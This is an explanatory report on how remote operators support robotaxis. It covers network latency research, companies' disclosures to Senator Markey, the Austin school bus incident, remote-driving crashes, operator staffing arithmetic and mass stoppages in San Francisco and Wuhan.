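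Some evidence suggests a small effect. According to Musicant and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval on simulated roads between towns found more sharp steering with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with 50, and a clearer increase at 250. The results could be consistent if faster roads leave less room for late corrections.

A half-second delay clearly impairs driving. In a simulation by Brudnak, which Musicant and colleagues summarise, a 500-millisecond delay made drivers 30% slower, yet they still deviated 148% more from the intended path. The Luxembourg car's loop delay is about this long, which supports keeping that car slow.

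Published limits on delay disagree. Provost and colleagues cite one source that found performance began to decline at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable after 500, and another that recommended no more than 170. The first source is a study of multiplayer games, which can show when delay annoys players or lowers their scores but is weak evidence for a limit on real streets.

Some experiments also leave out the worst drives. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), nine people who had never driven remotely with a delay drove a simulated vehicle. A run counted only if the vehicle did not roll over, did not leave the road for five seconds and averaged at least 18 km/h. These rules make control methods easier to compare, but they exclude the failures that matter most for safety, along with runs in which people coped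 by driving very slowly.

The evidence conflicts on whether varying delay makes control worse. *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* (Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist, 2026) cites a driving study in which people had better control with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds than with a varying delay that averaged 98 milliseconds. That result alone would be a strong argument for holding back video frames to keep the delay constant, but the 2019 simulator study with 28 drivers found no consistent harm from varying delay.

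Practice may explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment by Beech and colleagues, 40 people drove along winding simulated roads in four sessions a week apart, half with a constant delay and half with a varying one. Both groups improved and adapted faster when they came back, with no significant difference between the groups. But they only had to stay in the middle of the road, so the experiment did not test what happens if the delay suddenly lengthens as a pedestrian steps out.

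Adapting to a delay can also cause trouble when the delay changes. Beech and colleagues describe earlier driving experiments in which people who had got used to a delay drove worse than before once the researchers removed it. An operator who switches between vehicles with different delays may therefore start each session with slightly wrong timing.

### What the companies report

The table shows the self-reported figures that the seven companies gave Senator Markey's office in 2026. Several come from messages to his staff rather than from the published letters.

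| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | None published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None published | None published |
| Tesla | None published | None published |

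These numbers can't reliably rank the companies because they may not all measure the same delay. Waymo counts the time to transmit a piece of information, while Nuro gives a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds in its letter. The published answers don't make clear which companies include the time for camera and video processing. Motional's two figures may differ so much because video is far larger than a command and takes longer to prepare and send.

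Only May Mobility gave both a typical and a worst-case delay, and its worst case is about four times its typical one. The other companies' medians and averages could hide similar gaps. Tesla gave no figure, and that omission matters most because its operators may drive the vehicles remotely.

Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more than distance, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas. A signal from San Francisco travels roughly 10,000 kilometres further to the Philippines than to Arizona, and light in optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to cover that. Distance could therefore explain about half of the extra 100 milliseconds, with the route and equipment explaining the rest.

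Motional's delays in the two directions add up to 380 milliseconds. In that time, a car covers 5.3 metres at 50 km/h, 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 0.34 metres at 2 mph. Motional's operators don't drive, so these distances only illustrate what delay would mean for remote driving.

If an operator takes one second to notice a hazard and react, on top of the 380-millisecond delay, the car covers about 19 metres at 50 km/h, 6.2 metres at 10 mph and 1.2 metres at 2 mph before it starts to brake. A driver in the car would also need time to react, so the link adds only the distance covered during the 380 milliseconds. But if that figure leaves out the camera and the car's own response, the extra distance could be much longer. In Luxembourg, the camera and steering alone took nearly 400 milliseconds.

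### Why advice can wait longer

The ADS tracks the lane with its own sensors and corrects the steering itself, so a late answer from a remote adviser can't make the car swing from side to side. Waymo gives this as its reason for never having used remote driving, which it calls "far more sensitive to latency".

Network delay is also a small part of the time that advice takes. If an operator needs five seconds to study a scene and answer, the round trip over the network, at Waymo's median delays, adds 0.3 seconds from a US centre and 0.5 seconds from one abroad. This 0.2-second difference will rarely matter, and waiting for a free operator could easily add more.

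Markey's office says no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but it worries that May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds may be too slow in a dangerous situation. That worry seems misplaced if it is about emergencies. A car that needs a person's answer to avoid a crash within the next second is unsafe even with no network delay, because a person can't understand the scene and answer that quickly.

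Advice can still be out of date by the time the car acts on it. In the example above, more than five seconds pass between the camera taking the picture and the car acting on the answer. How much this matters depends on the question. Cones that close a lane will probably still be there an hour later, but a police officer may wave a car forward and raise a hand to stop it two seconds afterwards, and a green light may change while the operator is typing.

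The car's own check of the advice may not catch such a change if the car requested help because it could not interpret the officer or the light. In those cases, a second look by the remote operator just before the car moves would help more than a faster network.

### Ways to live with delay

Slowing down is the simplest remedy, since the distance a car covers during a delay is its speed times the delay. Tesla's 10 mph limit on direct control and the 2 mph limit on Waymo's unused tool both keep that distance short. But a slow car is a hazard in fast traffic, and a person standing half a metre in front of the bumper is in danger at almost any speed.

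A predictive display shows operators where the car probably is now, as well as where it was when the camera took the picture. Software uses the car's last known speed and direction to estimate how far it has moved during the delay, then draws that position over the old video. Musicant and colleagues tested a version in which a black extension of the car marked its estimated position 150 milliseconds later.

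Predictive displays help most when the delay is long. In Brudnak's simulation with a 500-millisecond delay, a predictive display raised speed by 29% and cut path deviation by 35%. Drivers were still about 10% slower than with no delay, and their path deviation was about 60% greater. In an experiment by Dybvik and colleagues with a 700-millisecond delay, people manoeuvring a vehicle into a marked area did 20% better with the display. Those who called themselves gamers improved almost twice as much.

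Musicant and colleagues found no benefit from a predictive display at 150 milliseconds, probably because the delay had done little harm. Their city route also depended heavily on decisions, such as whether to overtake, and a better estimate of the car's position does little to help with those. But Prakash and colleagues found a benefit with delays of 70 to 150 milliseconds when people drove at 10 km/h round bends and through lane changes. A predictive display may therefore be worth having for precise manoeuvres even on a good link.

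The display's main weakness is that it predicts only the movement of the operator's car. Pedestrians still appear where they were when the camera recorded them. The version Musicant and colleagues tested also assumed the car's velocity was constant, so its estimate would be least accurate when the car brakes or turns sharply.

In trajectory guidance, the operator sets a path and the vehicle steers along it using its own sensors, which have very little delay, so steering corrections don't have to cross the network. *Vehicle Teleoperation* compares a Smith predictor with a version of trajectory guidance in which the operator's station sends a series of positions and headings for the vehicle to reach. A Smith predictor is a controller that uses a model of the vehicle to estimate how it would respond without the delay.

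An operator who sends path commands still chooses the path from a delayed view, and someone may step into the vehicle's way before it gets there. The vehicle has to detect that person by itself, which it may not be able to do if its perception has failed.

Expiry times stop a vehicle from acting on a command that arrives too late. May Mobility writes that its system prevents vehicles from executing expired commands, though it doesn't disclose how soon they expire. The countdown should start when the camera takes the picture the operator is responding to. If it starts when the operator clicks, the vehicle could act on a command based on an old picture.

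In Khalil and Kwon's test system, the vehicle's computer tracks each picture's age by writing the time into a small patch of pixels before compressing the frame. The computer at the other end reads the patch and calculates the delay. Choosing a limit for that delay is harder. A short limit would reject good advice about roadworks whenever the network slowed down, while a long one could let through an answer about a traffic light that has since changed. Setting different limits for different questions would make more sense than using one for all of them.

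### When the link fails

A second network can take over when the first one fades. In the Modena tests, the car sent every packet of video over both 5G and the roadside radio. The radio was faster for 96.7% of packets. It delivered nearly all packets along the roads it covered, but failed abruptly at some junctions where buildings blocked the signal. 5G covered the whole route, but delivered only about 90% of packets at some busy junctions and between tall buildings. Cauchi and colleagues recommend using both, with roadside radio at the most dangerous places.

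The two links are useful as backups only if they don't fail for the same reason. A car with separate 4G and 5G connections may depend on a single core network, as the Luxembourg car did. Two mobile companies may have masts on the same roof or lose power in the same blackout. Roadside radio avoids some of these problems, but a city has to install and maintain it.

If every link fails, the vehicle has to operate without remote help. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, according to Waymo's letter, and its operators have instructions to escalate if the delay becomes significant. Nuro's vehicles automatically enter a safe state after a total loss of connection.

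Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. The objection is fair because a car often requests help when it can't work out how to proceed. It may have to stay where it is, possibly across a junction, until the link returns or a crew arrives.

A link can also fail without the operator noticing, because a frozen picture of a quiet street looks the same as a live one. Khalil and Kwon's controller checks whether its pictures are out of date and can bring the car to a safe stop. A human operator needs an equally clear warning that the picture is out of date.

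A remotely driven vehicle also needs a time limit after which it treats a gap in the signal as a lost connection. If it brakes at every brief gap, it will stop repeatedly in traffic and may be hit from behind. If it waits half a second at 10 mph, it travels another 2.2 metres on the last command it received before it starts to brake. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before it lets an operator take control, but a connection that is good at the start may not last until the car has cleared the lane.

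## What happens when the remote operator is wrong?

A remote operator's wrong answer can send a vehicle into an illegal or dangerous manoeuvre after its software has stopped it safely. The vehicle's sensors can catch some of these errors, such as a suggested path with a parked car in it. They are much less useful when the vehicle requested help because its software could not reliably interpret something it had detected. The best-documented mistake so far was a wrong answer to this kind of request, about a school bus in Austin, Texas.

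### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a remote agent's mistake about a school bus that was picking up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car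 behind did the same, but there was no crash.

The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines can't explain this error. It also seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, a possibility the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about. The Waymo stopped and three cars passed before it sent the question, so the delay would have had to last many seconds to hide the signals. A frozen picture could have hidden them, but the NTSB has not reported one.

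The NTSB opened its investigation in late January 2026 and has not yet determined the cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the likely length at 12 to 14 months, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months, so the final report is unlikely before early 2027.

### Why the agent may have answered "No"

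Until then, any explanation of the agent's answer is a hypothesis, including the ones below.

The prompt's wording may have caused confusion. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either question. "Active signals" is also vague and doesn't mention the stop arms. "Is a stop arm out?" would have been clearer, because a stop arm would be easier to recognise in a brief look than a strobing light that is dark in some video frames.

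A yes-or-no prompt may also push people to guess. If the agent could only choose yes or no, they couldn't report a blocked view or ask for a few more seconds. The NTSB quotes the question and the answer but doesn't describe the rest of the agent's screen. A "can't tell" button might help, as long as pressing it kept the car stopped and managers didn't penalize agents for using it.

With traffic moving around the stopped car, the agent may also have felt time pressure, thinking that the car was the problem and needed to get going.

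The other drivers may have been the most misleading cue. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, but this was weak evidence that its stop arm was retracted, because drivers in Austin often ignore stop arms. Waymo's chief safety officer said in a statement printed by CBS News that human drivers there had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year before the district reduced the number.

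Those cars may have misled the software as well. Shepardson, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, while the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the agent was a weaker check than an independent observer should be, because the traffic that prompted the question could also have persuaded the agent that the signals were off.

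### Which mistakes a vehicle can catch

All seven companies assured Markey that their automated driving systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed such advice. Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the assurance, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others.

| Operator's mistake | What the vehicle can check it against |
|---|---|
| Suggests a path through a parked car | Lidar and cameras, which detect the car |
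| Sends the vehicle into a closed lane | Cones and signs, if the software recognises them |
| Marks a real obstacle as free space | The original detection, which the operator has just told the software to disregard |
| Reports that a bus's active signals are off | The software's own uncertain reading of the signals |

The vehicle is least able to catch an operator's mistake on the kind of question that it needs the operator to answer. Lidar can measure where the parked car is, even if the operator is wrong about it. But if the software's reading of the bus's lights was uncertain enough to trigger a request for help, that reading was also a weak basis for overruling the operator's answer.

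A company can't solve this by having the software override the operator whenever their readings differ. The car would then wait behind every parked school bus it had misread, and consulting an operator would be pointless.

A company can give the software evidence besides the operator's answer. For example, a bus stopped in a traffic lane at five to eight on a school morning is probably loading pupils. Koopman points out that online apps track school buses, and suggests that Waymo could have used them to keep its cars away. The software could also use this data to flag an operator's "No" as suspicious.

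The car can also keep checking the operator's answer after receiving it. As the Waymo moved closer to the bus, its view of the stop arms should have improved. Either the software still didn't recognise them or it treated the operator's answer as final. Which of these happened is unclear from the NTSB's preliminary account, but the difference matters because a car that treats an answer as final loses its last chance to correct it.

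### How much doubt should a "no" leave?

How much weight a vehicle should give a remote operator's answer depends on how confident its software was beforehand. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers don't describe Waymo or the Austin case.

Suppose operators wrongly say "no" in 2% of the cases where a bus's signals are active, and rightly say "no" in 99% of the cases where they are inactive. Let p be the software's probability, before it asks, that the signals are active. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are active after a "no" is:

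0.02p / (0.02p + 0.99(1 − p))

If the software starts with a 60% estimate that the signals are active, then out of 10,000 such stops they are active in 6,000, and operators wrongly say "no" in 120 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 4,000, and operators rightly say "no" in 3,960. So 120 of the 4,080 "no" answers are wrong, and after a "no" there is still about a 3% chance that the signals are active.

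If the software starts at 95%, the signals are active in 9,500 of 10,000 stops, and operators wrongly say "no" in 190 of them. In the other 500 stops, the signals are inactive, and operators correctly say "no" in 495. That makes 190 of the 685 "no" answers wrong, or about 28%. The operators are as accurate as before, but their "no" is far less reliable because so few of the buses have inactive signals.

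The result also depends heavily on how accurate the operators are. If hurried operators missed active signals 10% of the time, the remaining chance would be about 13% in the first case and 66% in the second. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their operators intervene.

The calculation assumes that the software's confidence is accurate, so that signals it rates as 60% likely to be active are active 60% of the time. It also assumes that operators are no more likely to err on scenes that confuse the software than on other scenes. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, since low sun or a misleading line of traffic can confuse both the operator and the software.

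The NTSB has not published the software's estimate for the Austin bus. If the estimate was high, the remote operator's single "No" should not easily have overridden it.

### When to ask again and when to wait

A 3% chance of being wrong may be acceptable for a question about a parked van but not for one about children crossing. A company can set the limit by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If passing a bus with active signals is L times as bad as waiting needlessly for one with inactive signals, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below 1/(1 + L). If L is 20, the limit is about 5%, so the car that started at 60% could go and the one that started at 95% could not. If L is 100, the limit is about 1%, and neither car could go after only one answer.

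For a school bus, 100 seems closer to the truth than 20, and could well be too low, because passing puts a child at risk while waiting only delays a few people slightly.

Asking a second operator is much better than letting the first available operator decide alone, provided their errors are independent. A second "no" would cut the 28% to less than 1%, while a "yes" would raise it to about 97%, and the car should then clearly stay put. The software needs to ask a second operator only when an answer contradicts a confident reading or the possible harm is severe.

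But two people who see the same bad picture and read the same confusing question may make the same mistake. If the second operator repeats the first one's error half the time, two "no" answers still leave about a 16% chance that the signals are active. The second operator should not see the first answer, and would ideally get a different camera view and a differently worded question.

Sometimes the car only needs to wait. A school bus eventually pulls in its stop arms and drives away, and the car can then proceed without an operator's help. Drivers behind the car have little reason to object, since the law requires them to wait for an active bus too.

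Waiting works badly when the scene won't change by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith uses the jams during the San Francisco power cut to argue for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A traffic light may stay dead for hours, so a car waiting at one needs an answer. Getting a second opinion adds to the queue of requests, so it makes sense to save second opinions for questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

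A company can also avoid relying on remote operators where their mistakes would be dangerous. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when pupils were using school buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News. Koopman adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have cost Waymo money and left some passengers without rides, but it would have protected against errors by both the software and the operators.

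### Crashes while an operator was driving

When an operator drives a vehicle remotely, the operator's mistakes directly affect how it moves. Tesla has reported three crashes of this kind to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, according to Electrek (2026).

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. An operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car was carrying passengers.

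Both speeds were below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey in March 2026. A low limit makes a crash less severe, but it doesn't stop an operator from hitting something. The monitors in the cars didn't prevent contact with a fence and a barricade, and neither did automatic braking, if the cars had any while the operators drove. Both objects are easier to detect than many things on a street.

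The published descriptions don't explain why the operators drove into these objects. A poor camera view, delay or misjudgement could each be the cause.

In its report on the third crash, in Houston, Tesla entered the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which Electrek says it had not done in any of its other 21 reports on automated driving. The two Austin crashes came to light only in May 2026, when Tesla removed the redactions from its written descriptions. A search of the reports by driver type would have missed both.

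Mistakes in advice are even harder to find in crash data. Koopman's example of an agent who told a Waymo the colour of a traffic light before a mishap appears to refer to an incident in San Francisco in January 2024. According to Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a stopped Waymo moved off against a red light. The car then detected a moped crossing the junction and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it.

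The report doesn't mention a remote operator and gives the driver type as "None", which is not enough to confirm that an operator made the error. The form is a poor way to find out, because a person who only gives advice isn't the driver. Whatever the cause, the car moved off on the wrong signal and then detected the physical hazard, the same weakness and strength as in the table above. A faster moped might not have had time to stop.

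### NHTSA's school bus query

Waymo blames software for its school bus incidents before January 2026. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, December 2025), says that Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated the car as being in the bus's way.

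Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all the affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. The filing doesn't mention remote operators.

Violations continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the Austin district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator said most of the incidents happened after the fix was supposed to be complete.

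This is serious, but it doesn't establish that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents "most" means. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the offence. Koopman observes that the Austin reports exist mainly because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation.

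The query also doesn't show that operators caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's intention to "identify the causes". The update may have missed some situations, the software may have had another fault, or agents may have given more wrong answers. The update could also have led cars to consult agents in situations where they had previously driven on by themselves, although nobody has published evidence of that.

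Investigators can't tell these causes apart from the bus camera's footage, because in each case it shows a Waymo stopping and then driving past. They need Waymo's records of what the software detected, the question it sent to the agent and the agent's answer. So far, the NTSB has published an agent's answer only for the 12 January incident.

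## How many vehicles can one operator serve?

One remote operator can serve dozens of vehicles if each needs help rarely and briefly, but only a few if requests are frequent or slow to resolve. Companies publish almost none of the figures needed to calculate how many. A ratio that normally works can fail within minutes when a single event, such as a power cut, stops many vehicles at once.

### The fan-out formula

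Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The robotics researchers Olsen and Wood are known for a simple way to estimate it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. Suppose a robotaxi drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds. During those 10 minutes the operator can help 20 other cars, so one operator can serve 21 cars.

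That calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. If this adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to about 14. To get back to 21 without shortening the sessions, the company would have to improve its software so that the cars drove for 15 minutes between requests. A better replay or a clearer explanation of why the car stopped could achieve the same gain more cheaply.

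Small changes in the assumptions can produce very different answers. Hampshire and colleagues calculated in *Beyond safety drivers* (2020) that one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. By the fan-out formula, an operator whose sessions last 30 seconds could serve that many vehicles only if each one drove for about five days between requests.

### Why averages mislead

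The formula gives an upper limit, because an operator with 21 cars would be busy every second of the shift. Each request would have to arrive just as the last one ended. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly the waits grow. If an operator is busy for a share u of the time and sessions last S seconds on average, the average wait before a session starts is:

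S × u / (1 − u)

The table applies this to 30-second sessions and compares one operator working alone with ten who share a queue.

| Share of time operators are busy | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, ten operators sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |

These figures assume a large fleet, requests that arrive independently, and many short sessions with a few long ones. Sharing a queue helps because a long session occupies only one of the ten operators, and the next car goes to whoever is free. Companies therefore have good reason to pool their operators instead of giving each one a fixed set of vehicles, as in the ten-truck study described earlier.

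Pooling gives much less protection when requests are not independent. If a road closure makes 50 cars request help from a pool of ten operators in the same minute, the last car waits about two minutes even if every operator was free at the start. A company that plans only for its average request rate will have too few operators when this happens.

### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Some of those vehicles would have been charging or parked, so each agent probably had fewer than 43 on the road. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which does not spend all its time answering routine questions.

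The 70 is the number of remote operators Waymo has on duty at one time, not its whole remote workforce. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes 11,760 working hours a week. At 40 hours each, that is nearly 300 people before holidays and sick leave. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports that the company employs 70 remote operators.

The ratio of 43 to 1 is weak evidence of how well the cars drive by themselves. Waymo's vehicles cover more than four million miles a week, or about 340 for every hour an agent is on duty. Suppose agents spend half their time in sessions. At 20 seconds a session, each agent would handle 90 an hour, or one for about every 4 miles driven. At 60 seconds, each would handle 30 an hour, or one for about every 11 miles.

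These are illustrations, not estimates of Waymo's request rate. If the agents were busy only 5% of the time, the same workforce would be consistent with one 60-second session for every 113 miles. A company might well keep that much spare capacity for emergencies. Waymo drives roughly 10 miles for each paid ride, so the same 70 people could be supporting cars that need help on most trips or cars that need it about once in eleven trips.

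The February figures are also becoming outdated. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026), up from six in February. Waymo says requests grow more slowly than mileage because its software keeps improving, so the number of agents may not have grown as fast as the fleet.

### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said in November 2023 that its driverless cars started a remote session about every four to five miles and were in a session 2% to 4% of the time. It had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

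Those three numbers are enough to check the staffing. An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time would be busy 30% of the time, and one with 20 cars at 4% would be busy 80% of the time. The first would have plenty of spare time to handle a surge, but the second would have very little.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, added that the cars often began a session before it was clear they needed help, and resolved many sessions before a person looked. By his account, then, people helped the cars less often than the session rate of once every four or five miles.

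The figures came out after a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian that October. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts the accident and reports that regulators withdrew Cruise's permit and that the company later ceased operations. Cruise's numbers describe its own cars in 2023 and can't be used as estimates for Waymo's in 2026.

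### Why companies keep their request rates secret

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026 would disclose how often its vehicles get remote help. In its letter, Waymo describes the data as trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is "not material" to the performance of its automated driving system, since the cars resolve most of them on their own.

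May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies' figures aren't comparable because there is no standard way of counting. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies".

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy and that lawmakers and the public need the figures to understand the risks. Markey has asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

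May Mobility has a point that comparisons could mislead, because a car that requests help as a precaution and then resolves the problem itself would look worse than one that drives on until it is stuck. That is a reason to agree on a definition rather than publish nothing. Companies could count only the sessions in which a person gave an answer, and report how long those sessions took.

Companies could also disclose how long vehicles wait for an operator to answer, including the wait for the slowest 1% of requests. Wait times would reveal less about a company's software than the request rate, and they matter more to people stuck behind a stopped car. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it should be able to produce these figures.

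### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created the backlog described earlier.

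Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution. With a few dozen cars and an occasional broken traffic light, each check would have taken an agent a few seconds. During the power cut, hundreds of cars sent nearly identical requests under the same rule, and a car that got an answer could reach another dark light a few streets later and need another check.

This could overwhelm a pool of 70 agents. Suppose half of them are busy with ordinary requests, and 500 cars each send a request every five minutes that takes 30 seconds to answer. Those cars need 50 agents, but only 35 are free, so the queue grows by 30 requests a minute. If the confusion at the junctions stretches each session to a minute, the cars need 100 agents, more than the whole pool.

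*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator, gives the best public record of what followed, including figures that Waymo had given the regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. That is an average of nearly two stoppages per car, and at least 53 hours stalled in total. Some later accounts, including KQED's, mistake the stoppages for cars and report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

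In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two. The city's records show emergency workers moving Waymos in at least four incidents. SFMTA thinks the true number is higher because its staff put more urgent work ahead of writing reports.

Waymo had too few people answering its hotline for emergency services, as well as too few remote agents. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

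The delays affected emergency responses. At 5:14 p.m. the city sent out an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, although the city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called about that car was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo outside the burning substation.

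Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park and then return to their depots in waves. Yet the city received the most reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m. Suspending the service prevents new trips but leaves stopped cars in the road, and any car that has to drive to a parking place may meet more traffic lights that are out.

SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm the robotaxis did from the harm the power cut did. Many human drivers were also stuck in traffic that night. Still, there were 42 reported robotaxi incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

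### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since updated its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is probably the most useful change, because telling the cars about a power cut can prevent hundreds of them from sending operators the same request.

It also removes a check on the software. Waymo told the city that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident, but it hasn't disclosed how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed. The record is good evidence that the cars can do without the check if they made most of the crossings without an agent's confirmation, but weaker evidence if agents confirmed a large share.

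At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, adds that the company had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for triaging problems. Waymo would not say how many staff it had added, what its ratio of operators to cars was, or how long its cars had blocked traffic. In January, it had also declined to give state officials a timeline or the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

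One city supervisor asked how Waymo could rely on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, answered that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, because using an agent abroad adds a fraction of a second of network delay, while the cars waited for minutes. The number of available agents mattered far more, and Jain said only that Waymo can increase it when demand rises.

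Missy Cummings, the engineering professor, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operators for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be much harder to handle than the power cut, since it could also damage roads, mobile masts and the homes of the roadside crews. Backup operators would be little help if damage to the masts stopped them from connecting to the cars.

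### Mass stoppages in 2026

The largest stoppage of 2026 for which details are public happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. More than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, froze at about the same time. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries.

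Police blamed the Wuhan stoppages on a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), whereas in San Francisco the wait for agents helped to cause the stoppages. But passengers in Wuhan still had to wait for help. One needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative. Another told Information Age that, after repeated calls, the company cancelled the order and left the rider on an overpass among dump trucks. A company therefore needs enough staff to talk to its passengers as well as to help its cars.

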